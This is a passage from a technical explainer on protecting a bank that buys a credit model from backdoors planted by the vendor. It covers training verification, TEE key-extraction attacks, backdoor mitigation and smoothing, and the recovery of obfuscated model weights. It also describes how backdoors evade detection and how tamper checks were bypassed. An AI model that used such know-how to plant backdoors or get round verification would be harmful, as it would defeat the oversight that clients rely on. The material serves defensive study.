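Spot checks therefore work well against a firm that skips training to save money. A consultancy that skipped half the training would have to falsify hundreds of intervals. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would catch such a firm 99.3% of the time in their example. But if a firm altered 10% of the weights in a single update, checking half the blocks would catch it only 50% of the time.

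A client can improve these odds if it knows what kind of cheating to look for. Poisoned data enter the model through the blocks that receive the training examples, so AFTUNE lets the client concentrate its checks there. In one configuration, if 10% of the examples are poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks at random catches the firm 36% of the time. Checking only input blocks, at half that sampling rate, catches it 98% of the time. The firm must not learn about this strategy before it has committed to its records, or it could cheat in other blocks.

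Repeated purchases also make cheating easier to catch. If the consultancy retrained the model every quarter and falsified one interval each time, a bank that checked a tenth of the intervals would have about a 72% chance of catching it at least once in three years. But by then the bank might have been using models with falsified intervals for most of that period.

Su and colleagues calculate how large a deposit would make cheating unprofitable. In their example, about $493 is enough when the committee checks 5% of the intervals. But the required deposit rises with any private gain from cheating. If the consultancy expected to earn $1 million from selling loan approvals and needed to falsify only one interval, the deposit would have to be about $21 million, less the fee it would lose if caught. This figure assumes a 5% chance of detection and the paper's 0.5% allowance for wrongly rejecting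 honest work. Few consultancies could put up that much for a loan model, so the bank would do better to replay every interval, which might not cost much for a model that takes a few hours to train.

### Who chooses the random numbers

A checker who repeats the entire training run can still miss a backdoor if the firm chose the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain training methods, a firm can plant an undetectable backdoor by tampering only with these numbers, while following the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Repeating the training with the same numbers would produce the same model, so the checker would approve it.

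Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them together, provided at least one server is honest. The bank and the consultancy could also generate them jointly. The consultancy sends a commitment to a random string, the bank replies with a string of its own, and the consultancy then reveals its string. They combine the two strings bit by bit, so neither side can control the result. If the consultancy refuses to reveal its string, the bank should not just try again, because the consultancy might be waiting for a result it likes.

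The same concern applies to the starting weights. In OVIG, the client publishes the starting model and random seeds before training begins, which addresses the concern if the client chose them independently. In AFTUNE, the provider publishes a fingerprint of its own base model, and the client trusts that model. Every block of the fine-tuning could still pass verification if the base model already contained a backdoor. Training Witnesses gives the verifier the full starting state, but the client still has to ask where that state came from.

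The proof also has to cover any steps after training. If the consultancy obfuscated the model before delivery but left that step out of the procedure, the proof would be about a file that the bank never received.

### How far to trust the hardware

A firm could avoid sampling by training the whole model inside a TEE. A TEE proves what program it is running by remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key, and the client checks the signature using certificates from the manufacturer. If the program is the agreed training procedure, the client doesn't need to repeat any of the training.

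Training entirely inside a TEE is still too slow for many models. Jin and colleagues found that training a fairly small image model this way took about 31 times as long as normal, and larger language models did not fit into the TEE's memory, so they used it only for spot checks. TEEs for graphics processors are starting to appear, but support varies by hardware type.

Attestation is reliable only while its key stays secret, and researchers have extracted such keys. Two practical attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, can extract secrets from TEEs, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) says TEE.fail recovered a complete key that Intel's TDX system uses to certify its attestations. Someone with that key could sign a false statement about what a machine had run. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites another 2025 attack, WireTap, which broke the server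 version of Intel's older SGX system.

TEE.fail and Battering RAM require someone to install a device inside the machine. *TEE Anchor* concludes that machines in closely guarded places, such as cloud providers' data centres, are better protected. Guarding a machine against outsiders wouldn't stop a consultancy that owned it from installing the device itself, so the bank should insist on a TEE in a data centre that the consultancy doesn't control.

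Physical security isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on TEEs out of their analysis and acknowledge that AFTUNE's guarantees fail if the TEE does. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on secure hardware, which may justify the extra computation for a small model that handles large sums of money.

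### Verifying computation and verifying expertise

These systems suit a client that has specified the training itself and lacks only the computing power to run it. The client supplies the data and training settings in AFTUNE, and publishes a complete specification of the job in OVIG.

If the consultancy writes the specification, as it would for the bank, even a perfect proof shows only that it followed that specification. A harmless-looking step in it might still serve another purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues called this case, in which the client lacks expertise, considerably harder and left it for future work. The newer systems don't solve it either, because they only check a run against a declared procedure.

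The bank could hire an auditor to judge the procedure. The auditor would read it under a confidentiality agreement and give the bank a fingerprint of the approved version. The consultancy would then prove that each new model came from that version. Training Witnesses already has the verifier check the run against a fingerprint of the update procedure, so adding an auditor seems feasible, although nobody appears to have tested this in a commercial purchase.

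The auditor would need to return only when the consultancy changed its procedure, not every time it retrained the model. But the auditor would have to understand the procedure well enough to tell whether it was dishonest, and would also have to judge whether the training data were genuine and suitable.

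## Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

A client that can't judge the firm's training procedure or count on finding a backdoor could instead use the model in a way that stops a backdoor from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024; published version June 2025) proves that this is sometimes possible, even for undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

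### The simplest case

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the right answer f(x) is a linear function of the input with no constant term, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose also that inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and that arithmetic wraps round, so 999 + 1 = 0. The model M is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the firm may have chosen which ones. To find f(x), the client does the following:

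1. It picks a random number r from 0 to 999.
2. It asks the model for M(x + r) and M(r).
3. It subtracts the second answer from the first.

If both answers are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x).

For example, let f(x) = 3x, and suppose the firm has planted a wrong answer at x = 120, where the right answer is 360. The client picks r = 547 and submits 120 + 547 = 667 and 547. The model returns 2,001, which wraps to 1, and 1,641, which wraps to 641. The difference is −640, which wraps to 360, the right answer. The client never submits 120, so the planted answer has no effect.

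Because r is equally likely to be any of the thousand numbers, so is x + r, whatever x is. Each query has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so both answers are right at least 98% of the time. If the client makes 15 independent tries and takes the majority answer, it can go wrong only if at least eight tries fail. Even if each try fails 2% of the time, the chance of that is:

Σ C(15, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(15−k), summed from k = 8 to 15, ≈ 1.4 × 10^−10

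That is about one in 7 billion, and it takes 30 queries. The figure holds for every x, including those where the model is always wrong. The firm can't change this through its choice of which inputs the model gets wrong, because it has to choose them before the client picks r.

### What the client has to assume

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this kind of procedure mitigation. A local mitigator corrects the answer to one input at a time, as in the example, while a global mitigator produces a new model. In both cases, the result must be essentially the same as what the client would get from a clean model chosen without the firm's influence.

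Both kinds need only the model's answers, not its weights, so the firm can obfuscate the model and keep its methods secret. However, the proofs treat the model as a fixed function. This is true of an ordinary file on the client's machine, but a firm that hosts the model could change its answers from one query to the next.

The client doesn't have to trust the model's accuracy either, since it can measure that on held-out cases. But it must assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern and that the inputs have a known distribution.

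### Correcting one answer at a time

The x + r trick fails for ordinary quantities such as salaries, which don't wrap round. Adding a random amount to a high salary could give a figure far outside the model's tested range. Even within that range, the distribution of x + r would depend on x, so a dishonest applicant could influence which inputs the client submits.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by having the client pick two random points on a straight line through x. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so the client can calculate the output at x from the outputs at the two points. If the points are 8 and 10 units from x in the same direction and the outputs are 0.58 and 0.60, the rate is 0.01 per unit and the output at x is 0.50. The client repeats this many times and takes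 the median.

Working back magnifies errors. If the model had answered 0.59 instead of 0.58, the estimate would have been 0.55, turning an error of 0.01 into one of 0.05. The problem grows with the number of input fields, n, because in many dimensions random points tend to lie far from x and at similar distances from it. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the proof requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the right answer on at least 99% of inputs. With 320 × s tries, the chance of failure is at most 4e^(−s). A chance below one in a billion takes s = 23, or 7,360 tries and up to 14,720 queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that is about 15 seconds per application.

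The firm can also still control where the answer falls within the margin δ. If the bank refuses applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, and δ is 5 percentage points, the firm could sell approvals to applicants at 14%, but not to those at 40%.

A refined version uses labelled cases to remove any consistent bias the firm introduced, provided the noise in the true answers is small and symmetric. The factor by which it magnifies errors eventually grows more slowly than n. But with the constants in the published proof, the bound on its failure rate is meaningless at the stated accuracy until the client has more than 10^17 labelled cases. The method may work with far fewer, but the proof doesn't establish that.

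The same approach works for polynomials if the client takes more points on each line, but the accuracy requirement becomes extreme.

### Rebuilding the whole model

Global mitigation applies to rules that make a yes-or-no decision from the answers to yes-or-no questions. Any such rule can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of "yes" answers to a chosen set of questions is odd or even. The method requires every nonzero weight in the true rule to be at least some threshold τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few questions meet this condition.

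The client queries the model to find out which parities matter. It then discards the model and estimates the weights from its own labelled cases. The firm could influence the new model only by changing the list of parities, and any sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, except with negligible probability.

"Sufficiently accurate" means an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For a tree that uses up to three questions per input, τ is 1/4, so the model may be wrong on at most one input in 2,304.

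| Pattern of the right answers | What the client gets | How accurate the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with numbers that wrap round | The exact answer | Right on 99% of inputs |
| Linear, 50 ordinary fields | An answer within 5 percentage points | Within 0.005 points on 99% of inputs |
| Quadratic, 50 ordinary fields | An answer within 5 percentage points | Within about 0.000000005 points on 97.5% of inputs |
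| Tree of up to three yes-or-no questions | A new model | Wrong on at most 1 input in 2,304 |

### Does credit scoring qualify?

The bank's loan model falls far short of these conditions. A borrower either defaults or repays, so a model that predicts a 5% chance of default is off by 5 or 95 percentage points for every borrower, while the second row of the table allows 0.005. The refined version allows some randomness, but for 50 fields and a 5-point margin, the noise could have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points, compared with about 22 points for the outcome of a loan with a 5% chance of default. For the decision tree, a model that was wrong about 5% of borrowers would make over a hundred times the allowed number of mistakes.

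The bank could try to avoid this by treating the true probability of default as the right answer. But it never observes that probability, so it couldn't check whether the model was accurate enough.

Another problem is that the theorems assume every combination of values in the permitted range is equally likely, whereas real salaries cluster and correlate with addresses and loan amounts. The mitigator would therefore mostly submit applications unlike any the bank has received. The bank can infer little from its held-out test about the model's accuracy on those applications, and it has no outcomes to check the predictions against.

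If default really did follow a linear rule, the bank might be able to learn it without the consultancy. Fitting a linear function to 50 fields takes at least about 50 examples, and more when outcomes are noisy, but the bank has thousands of past loans. Mitigation is more useful when labelled cases are scarce, because the basic local method needs none beyond those used to check the model's accuracy. Mitigation would suit a client that buys a fast approximation of a slow but exact calculation, where the client can choose the inputs and there is no noise, as long as the calculation is nearly linear.

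Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no general-purpose method exists, because when the right answers have no structure, mitigation takes about as many labelled cases or queries as learning the task from scratch. They report that Christiano and colleagues proved a similar limit in 2024 for defenders who can read the weights.

The proofs are even further from covering language models. *Backdoors in ML* (2026), Alam and Saalmann's notes on an MIT lecture by Vafa, who co-wrote the paper, lists among its open questions how well mitigation works in practice and whether natural language has the necessary structure.

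### Adding noise to the inputs

A simpler measure, called randomised smoothing, is to run the model on many slightly altered copies of each application and take the most common answer. The buyer only has to query the model, and the method doesn't assume that the right answer is a linear function of the input.

Alam and Saalmann give the standard guarantee. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model gives its most common answer on a share p of the noisy copies, no change to the input smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter that answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of £500 to the requested loan amount. If the model refuses 99% of the copies, no change below about £1,160 can turn the refusal into an approval. If it refuses only 60%, the protected range shrinks to about £127.

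More noise protects against larger changes but makes the decisions less accurate, because the model can no longer distinguish applicants who really differ. The client also has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor uses. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that a firm that knows the noise level can plan for it. Smoothing also doesn't help if the model is wrong about every application close to a particular person's.

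It is also unclear how to add noise to text. In a tax example from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the trigger is the way someone writes an address, such as "St." for "Street". The bank could put all addresses into a standard form and round loan amounts to the nearest £100 before giving them to the model. This has almost no downside and would disable a trigger hidden in those details, but not one hidden elsewhere.

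### Training the model further

The client could also train the delivered model a little more on its own clean data, hoping to overwrite any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that further training does not reliably remove every backdoor.

In experiments, how well a defence works depends heavily on the particular backdoor. *TARE* (2026) found that after the same further training, triggers still worked 1.5% of the time on average for one set of backdoored models and 36.9% for another. Against a second type of attack, three standard defences failed in all eight runs. The researchers' own version of NAD, one of the three, failed in all 14 runs until they corrected a mistake in their set-up, after which it succeeded in 13. They also found that in their image tests the defender had been training on exactly the images the attacker had mislabelled, now with the right labels, an advantage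 a real client would not have.

A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure how often the trigger still works, but the bank doesn't know the trigger, so it can't tell which of these results it has achieved. Further training is also costly and often makes a model worse at unrelated tasks, according to *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025). Getting worse at unrelated tasks matters less for a loan model, which has a single task. But the bank also needs weights that it can usefully retrain, and obfuscation is meant to prevent that.

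### Dividing the work between two firms

The bank could buy a model from each of two consultancies and approve a loan only if both models approve it. If the bank thinks there is a 2% chance that each firm planted a backdoor, and the firms act independently, the chance that both did is 0.04%. Even if both did, an applicant would have to buy a trigger from each firm and fit both triggers into one application. The bank needs only the models' answers, so both firms can obfuscate their models.

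This rule protects against false approvals but not false refusals, since either firm could still blacklist people. With three models and a majority vote, one dishonest firm could decide the outcome only when the two honest models disagree.

The bank pays for every extra model, and even models without backdoors will sometimes disagree. If two models disagree on 5% of 100,000 applications, the bank has to review or refuse 5,000. The models may also share a backdoor, because both firms might have started from the same public model. And an input designed to fool one model can also fool others (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*).

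Alternatively, one firm could design the training procedure and another could run it. The designer would never handle the weights, but would have to show its methods to a possible competitor. In a related safeguard called diverse double-compiling, software developers use a second, independent compiler to check that the first hasn't inserted anything. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends it for the software that turns a model into a running program, because compromised software can reinsert a backdoor after someone has removed it.

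### Leaving the final decision to people or a second model

Human review offers little protection against a backdoor if the model decides what people review. In the tax example, a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns. Officials examine the flagged returns, and the authority accepts the rest without checking them. If a backdoor makes the model mark a fraudulent return as honest, no official will examine that return.

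The bank should also review some approvals at random. If the consultancy sold 100 approvals a year and the bank reviewed a random 2% of all its approvals, the chance that it would review at least one of the sold ones would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The reviewer would still have to recognise that the approval was more than an ordinary mistake, which would be easier if the applicant had a terrible credit record than if the applicant was borderline.

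Reviewing every application would offer more protection but remove most of the reason for buying a model. The bank could instead use a simple scorecard of its own to block automatic approval, and have a person review any application to which the scorecard gives a chance of default above, say, 20%. The consultancy could then sell automatic approvals only to applicants who looked fairly safe on the scorecard. A lower threshold would leave the consultancy fewer approvals to sell, but it would also send more good applicants to a reviewer, including some whom the consultancy's model was right to approve.

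## Does obfuscation of neural networks hold up in practice?

In theory, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) protects a delivered model as well as any other obfuscation of similar size could, but nobody can yet run it on a useful neural network. Firms can use simpler methods today, but in 2026 researchers defeated several of these methods and recovered working models.

### How far iO is from a real model

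Machina iO, a team within the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to turn iO into working software. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a Zero Knowledge podcast newsletter about an interview with two team members. The figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate.

A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs. If it answers yes or no, a readable list of all its answers takes 16 bits, so a 50-gigabyte obfuscated version is about 25 billion times as large. Obfuscation is pointless at this size, because anyone can learn the whole function by trying all 16 inputs.

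The bank's loan model would be far larger. If each of its 50 fields were 20 bits long, its input would be 1,000 bits. A very small network, with one layer of 20 units between the inputs and the output, would have about 1,000 weights and need about as many multiplications per prediction. Multiplying two 20-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes more than 2,000 logic gates, so the circuit would have roughly two million gates. BERT-Base, a language model that is small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many weights as this network.

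The team's software also left out much of the full method in 2025. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the software hid a secret key inside the circuit, but not the circuit itself. The team could not prove one component secure, had not built the step that turns a weaker kind of obfuscation into iO, and thought its security settings might be too optimistic. If the six-hour figure comes from a version with these limits, a complete version would take longer.

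An obfuscated program could take enormously longer to run than the original. Suegami and colleagues replaced one of the slowest parts of earlier designs with simple matrix multiplication, which they estimate is at least 2^118 times faster. The new step takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated time needed to run the obfuscated program, so the full run takes more than 10^33 times as long as that step. Even if the step took only a nanosecond, a single run would take more than 10^24 seconds, over two million times the age of the universe.

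Sahai, who helped design the 2021 construction, told Communications of the ACM that its overhead was too high to be worth estimating. In the same article, Barak was more optimistic, noting that the first versions of other cryptographic tools were "almost comically inefficient" and that researchers later improved them by about 20 orders of magnitude. An improvement of that size would cut 10^24 seconds to about three hours, still far too slow for one loan decision.

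Faster designs also tend to rely on less familiar assumptions. Diamond iO depends on two newer variants of learning with errors (LWE). Its designers introduced one of them, and other researchers have found attacks on some uses of the second. Suegami argued that changes to the construction would prevent these attacks, but a firm that wanted to keep its secrets safe for decades would have reason to wait.

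PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026. A function of that size has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, too many to list, so there would finally be something for obfuscation to hide. But the roadmap was only 10% complete, and the iO articles listed on PSE's blog, the latest from May 2026, do not include such a result. The target is also far below the loan model's 1,000 input bits.

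Theory also sets a minimum overhead, but a low one. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient iO method must add a number of gates at least proportional to s/log s to some circuits with s gates and several outputs. The proof assumes that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, which almost all computer scientists believe. For two million gates, s/log s is about 95,000, or 5% of the original, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified.

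Lu and colleagues also cite earlier work on iO designs that produce an obfuscated program about twice as long as the original, plus an amount that depends on the length of the input. The present overhead of iO therefore comes from the known constructions, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

Another of their results could affect the loan model more if the model looks up each applicant's postcode in a huge public table. The firm would like to obfuscate only the model and leave the table outside the program. Under the same assumption, Lu and colleagues prove that no general method can do this while keeping the obfuscated program's size independent of the table's. The firm could put the table inside the program before obfuscating it, but that would make an already impractical computation much larger.

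### What firms can do instead

A firm can change how a model looks much more easily. Software can rename the layers, merge or split them, and save the result in an unusual format without changing the model's answers. This hides the design from a casual reader and hardly slows the model down, but the device running the model must still load the weights into memory.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices, that someone who controls the device can copy the model from it. They argue that protection has to cover the stored file and every form the model takes while it loads and runs. Encrypting the file is not enough, because the device has to decrypt it to run the model.

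A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the decrypted weights out of the device owner's reach, but on most devices it has little memory and can't use the graphics processor. Several systems therefore split the work. The TEE disguises the weights and sends them to the graphics processor, which does most of the arithmetic. The TEE then corrects the results with a key that never leaves it.

For example, suppose two secret weights are 2 and 5, and the inputs are 3 and 4. The correct result is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. The TEE multiplies both weights by a secret number, say 7, and sends the graphics processor 14 and 35. The processor returns 14 × 3 + 35 × 4 = 182, and the TEE divides by 7 to get 26.

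Zhou and colleagues show that seven published obfuscation schemes are built from four basic disguises. A layer's weights form a grid, and each column produces one of the layer's outputs.

| Disguise | What it hides | What the TEE must do to correct the results |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each column by a secret number | The size of the weights | One division per result |
| Shuffle the columns | Which column does which job | Put the results back in order |
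| Change a small share of the weights | The values of those weights | One multiplication per changed weight |
| Add multiples of a few secret patterns to the columns | The exact values of all the weights | A few multiplications per input and result |
| Add a different random number to every weight | Almost everything | As much work as the original calculation |

The method in the last row, which is not one of the four, would be much safer, but the TEE would gain nothing by using the graphics processor. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 results, the full calculation takes about 590,000 multiplications, while undoing the first disguise takes 768 divisions. The schemes are fast because they disguise the weights in simple ways, which also makes them easier to attack.

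Even simple disguises slow a model down considerably. Zhou and colleagues timed one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks under ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme that combines three of the disguises. The block took 923 milliseconds, but the graphics processor worked for only about 6 of them. Most of the time was spent moving data in and out of the TEE and correcting the results. This was a research prototype, and a commercial version would probably be faster.

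### Models that researchers recovered in 2026

Zhou and colleagues tried to recover models protected by five published schemes and by a combination of all four disguises. They used four text or image models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters. On average, the recovered models answered correctly about 90% of the time, whichever scheme had protected them. Someone with full access to the original weights would have reached 91.1%, and someone without the protected file 62.5%.

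In a test on BERT-Base, an attacker with only the public version of the model and a few labelled examples could classify texts as positive or negative with 58.2% accuracy, not much better than guessing. The model recovered from ArrowCloak's obfuscation reached 92.6%, close to the original model's 93.2%.

These results depend on several conditions. The attacker controlled the device and recorded several disguised versions of the same weights, which most of the stronger schemes produce by regularly changing their keys. The attacker also had labelled examples equal to at most 1% of the original training data. Most importantly, the firm had made the protected model by fine-tuning a public one, and the attacker knew which. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the public model's weights are close to the hidden ones. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, but the gap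 between 62.5% and 90% is so large and consistent that chance is unlikely to explain it.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recovered models protected by ArrowCloak using only the public starting model and the disguised weights, without any labelled examples or queries. Across six combinations of model and task, they correctly matched at least 99.92% of the shuffled columns. The three recovered classifiers were within 1.59 percentage points of the originals' accuracy and gave the same answers as the originals 94% to more than 99% of the time. For BERT-Base, the whole procedure took less than 12 seconds.

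ArrowCloak's designers argued mathematically that recovering the weights was as hard as solving LWE, one of the problems on which iO relies. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to resemble LWE. The argument also assumed that fine-tuning changes weights in a pattern close to a bell curve, which was often untrue. BERT-Base met this assumption in all 73 protected layers, but the researchers still recovered the model.

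A firm could strengthen the obfuscation by increasing the number of secret patterns. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base and compared the extra arithmetic in the TEE with the computation needed to run all the protected layers there.

| Number of secret patterns | How often the recovered model agreed with the original | TEE's extra arithmetic, as a share of running the layers there |
|---|---|---|
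| 1 (the published scheme) | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task had two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But disguising the layers this well gave the firm no advantage over keeping them inside the TEE.

A consultancy that trained its loan model from scratch would be safe from these two attacks, because there would be no public model to compare it with. It might still be vulnerable to an attack that Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, which needs no public starting model and works against systems where the TEE saves time by reusing a small stock of secret random numbers. They recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in about six minutes, and say the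 attack also works on models with 405 billion.

Saini and colleagues found a similar weakness in checks meant to protect the client. In two systems, the TEE inserts questions with known answers into the graphics processor's work to detect tampering. The researchers bypassed these checks completely. If the bank used such a system, an intruder on its servers could change loan decisions without the TEE detecting it.

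These findings are bad for clients as well as firms, because a disguise that fails to protect the firm's secrets from a determined thief could still hide them from an honest auditor. A bank's auditor would normally study the delivered file as it is, and the disguise could make the weights meaningless to that auditor. A competitor with a stolen copy would have much more reason to spend time removing the disguise.

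### The defenders' reply

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, claim a much stronger guarantee. Their system disguises the whole model inside the TEE before the client uses it. For each query, the TEE disguises the input, the graphics processor runs the entire disguised model, and the TEE restores the result. This takes only two exchanges with the TEE, however many layers the model has. Mao and colleagues say they have proved from information theory that the disguised model leaks nothing about the original weights. Such a guarantee would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because it does not depend on some problem being hard to solve.

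In tests on models ranging from the image classifier ResNet-18 to the language model GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues attacked Amulet, so their results are not evidence that it fails. But ArrowCloak's theoretical argument also looked convincing until other researchers examined it. Before a firm entrusts a valuable model to Amulet, independent cryptographers should check its proof and whether the software meets the proof's assumptions.

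Zhou and colleagues also propose a defence. It adds two further disguises that mix the columns and rows of the grid together, and takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. Against their own attack, the recovered models averaged 62.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the best earlier scheme on the same tasks. On average, an attacker could do about as well without the protected file. The one exception was a language model, for which the attacker reached 67% with the file and only 51% without it.

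The researchers warn that they tested the new scheme only against their existing attack and did not try to adapt that attack to it. ArrowCloak's designers had similar evidence in 2025, when the best attack they knew worked almost as poorly against their scheme as an attack made without the file. Within about a year, two research groups had found better attacks. The new scheme may last longer, but there is little reason yet to rely on it.

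Defenders can also reasonably object that some attacks assume too much. Huang and colleagues conclude that many attacks on mobile AI rely on strong assumptions about how firms deploy their models, although they also find existing defences only partial. The objection is weaker for a bank that runs a model on its own servers, because these attacks require control of everything outside the TEE, and the bank has that control.

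The consultancy may not need to obfuscate the model if it can run the whole model inside a TEE. Mao and colleagues report that Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as doing this, which implies that the TEE takes roughly 20 to 40 times as long as an unprotected run. That slowdown is a serious problem for a large language model on a phone, but it hardly matters for a network with 1,000 weights. For larger models, some recent data-centre graphics processors have their own TEE. Without obfuscation, the consultancy would depend entirely on the hardware, and the bank, as the machine's owner, could carry out the physical attacks that have extracted secrets from some TEEs.

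### Copying a model from its answers

Obfuscation cannot stop a client from recording a model's answers and training a new model to imitate them. This is a form of model extraction, often called distillation when the new model is smaller than the original. Mao and colleagues do not aim to prevent such copying, since it requires only that the model work normally.

The 62.5% accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured without the protected file gives some idea of how well an attacker can copy a model from few answers. Their attacker fine-tuned the public model on labelled examples, which it could collect by querying the protected one. The 1% limit allowed only about 670 examples for classifying texts as positive or negative. The resulting models were poor, with accuracy between 46% and 72% depending on the model and task. These results make obfuscation look valuable to the firm, because the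 copies made from the protected files were much better.

But a client with its own copy of the model doesn't have to stop at 1%. At 1,000 queries a second, a bank could collect 670 answers in less than a second and 67,000, about the size of the original training set, in just over a minute. It already has plenty of real applications to submit and can invent others. The 62.5% therefore measures what an attacker can do with few examples, and a client that collected more would probably do better.

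The firm could make copying harder by returning less information. Amulet, for example, can give the user the final answer without the model's confidence in it. The bank could copy a 50-field scorecard from 51 total scores. If the scorecard returned only "approve" or "refuse", each answer would contain at most one bit of information. If its 50 weights and constant each had 20 binary digits, exact recovery would then generally take at least 1,020 queries, 20 times as many. At the same speed, 1,020 queries would still take only about a second.

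The bank would also lose the predicted chance of default, which it needs to decide what interest to charge and how much money to set aside for losses. It can't decide either from an approval alone, so it would probably refuse to buy a model that didn't output this figure.

If the bank copied the model's answers, it would get a model that makes similar decisions, but it would learn little about what the original network computes internally. Good obfuscation could therefore still protect the consultancy's design.

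## Does looking inside find what was planted?

If the consultancy delivers its model without obfuscation, or shows the readable version to the bank's auditor, the auditor can study the architecture, every weight, and perhaps the training data. Some backdoors would still go undetected, while others are fairly easy to find, depending largely on how the firm planted them and how much the auditor already knows about what they do.

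### What a firm can hide in a readable model

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that in some networks with one hidden layer, a firm can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect from the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for a large class of deep feedforward networks, which pass data through many layers in one direction. This proof assumes that lattice problems are hard, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, the first layer is random and fixed, and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

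Many readable models don't meet these conditions. In the second theorem, only the first layer may compress the data, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that a classifier would probably have to compress it again later. The bank's model turns 50 fields into a single probability of default, so the theorem probably doesn't cover it. The model may still be unsafe, because nobody has proved that such a network can't hide a backdoor.

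Both backdoors also depend on the consultancy controlling the random numbers used in training, so the bank could rule them out by generating those numbers jointly with the consultancy.

### A game with one suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the defender an easier task. Instead of deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, the defender looks at one input and decides whether it sets off a backdoor. A bank with a good method for this could use it every time the model approved a loan. The task takes the form of a game about functions that answer yes or no:

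1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from an agreed class, and a probability distribution for the inputs.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and must say which pair it received.

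The referee draws the trigger because defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose it. A real firm chooses its trigger, so the bank would be in a worse position than the defender in the game.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, a scorecard that approves or refuses applicants using 50 yes-or-no fields has a VC dimension of 51. The best defence wins with probability:

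max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The defender therefore does well if the backdoor changes a much smaller share of answers than 1/VC.

The defender runs the suspect function on a sample of random inputs and uses the outputs to predict what its output on the suspicious input should be. The defender then repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

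Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000 and each sample contains 20,000 answers. About 82% of the samples will contain no changed answers, so the backdoor will have little influence on the vote. For the 50-field scorecard, the proof implies that the defender would win more than 99% of the time, given enough repetitions. For a class with a VC dimension of 100,000, the proof would guarantee nothing better than guessing. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so the guarantee is of little use for large ones.

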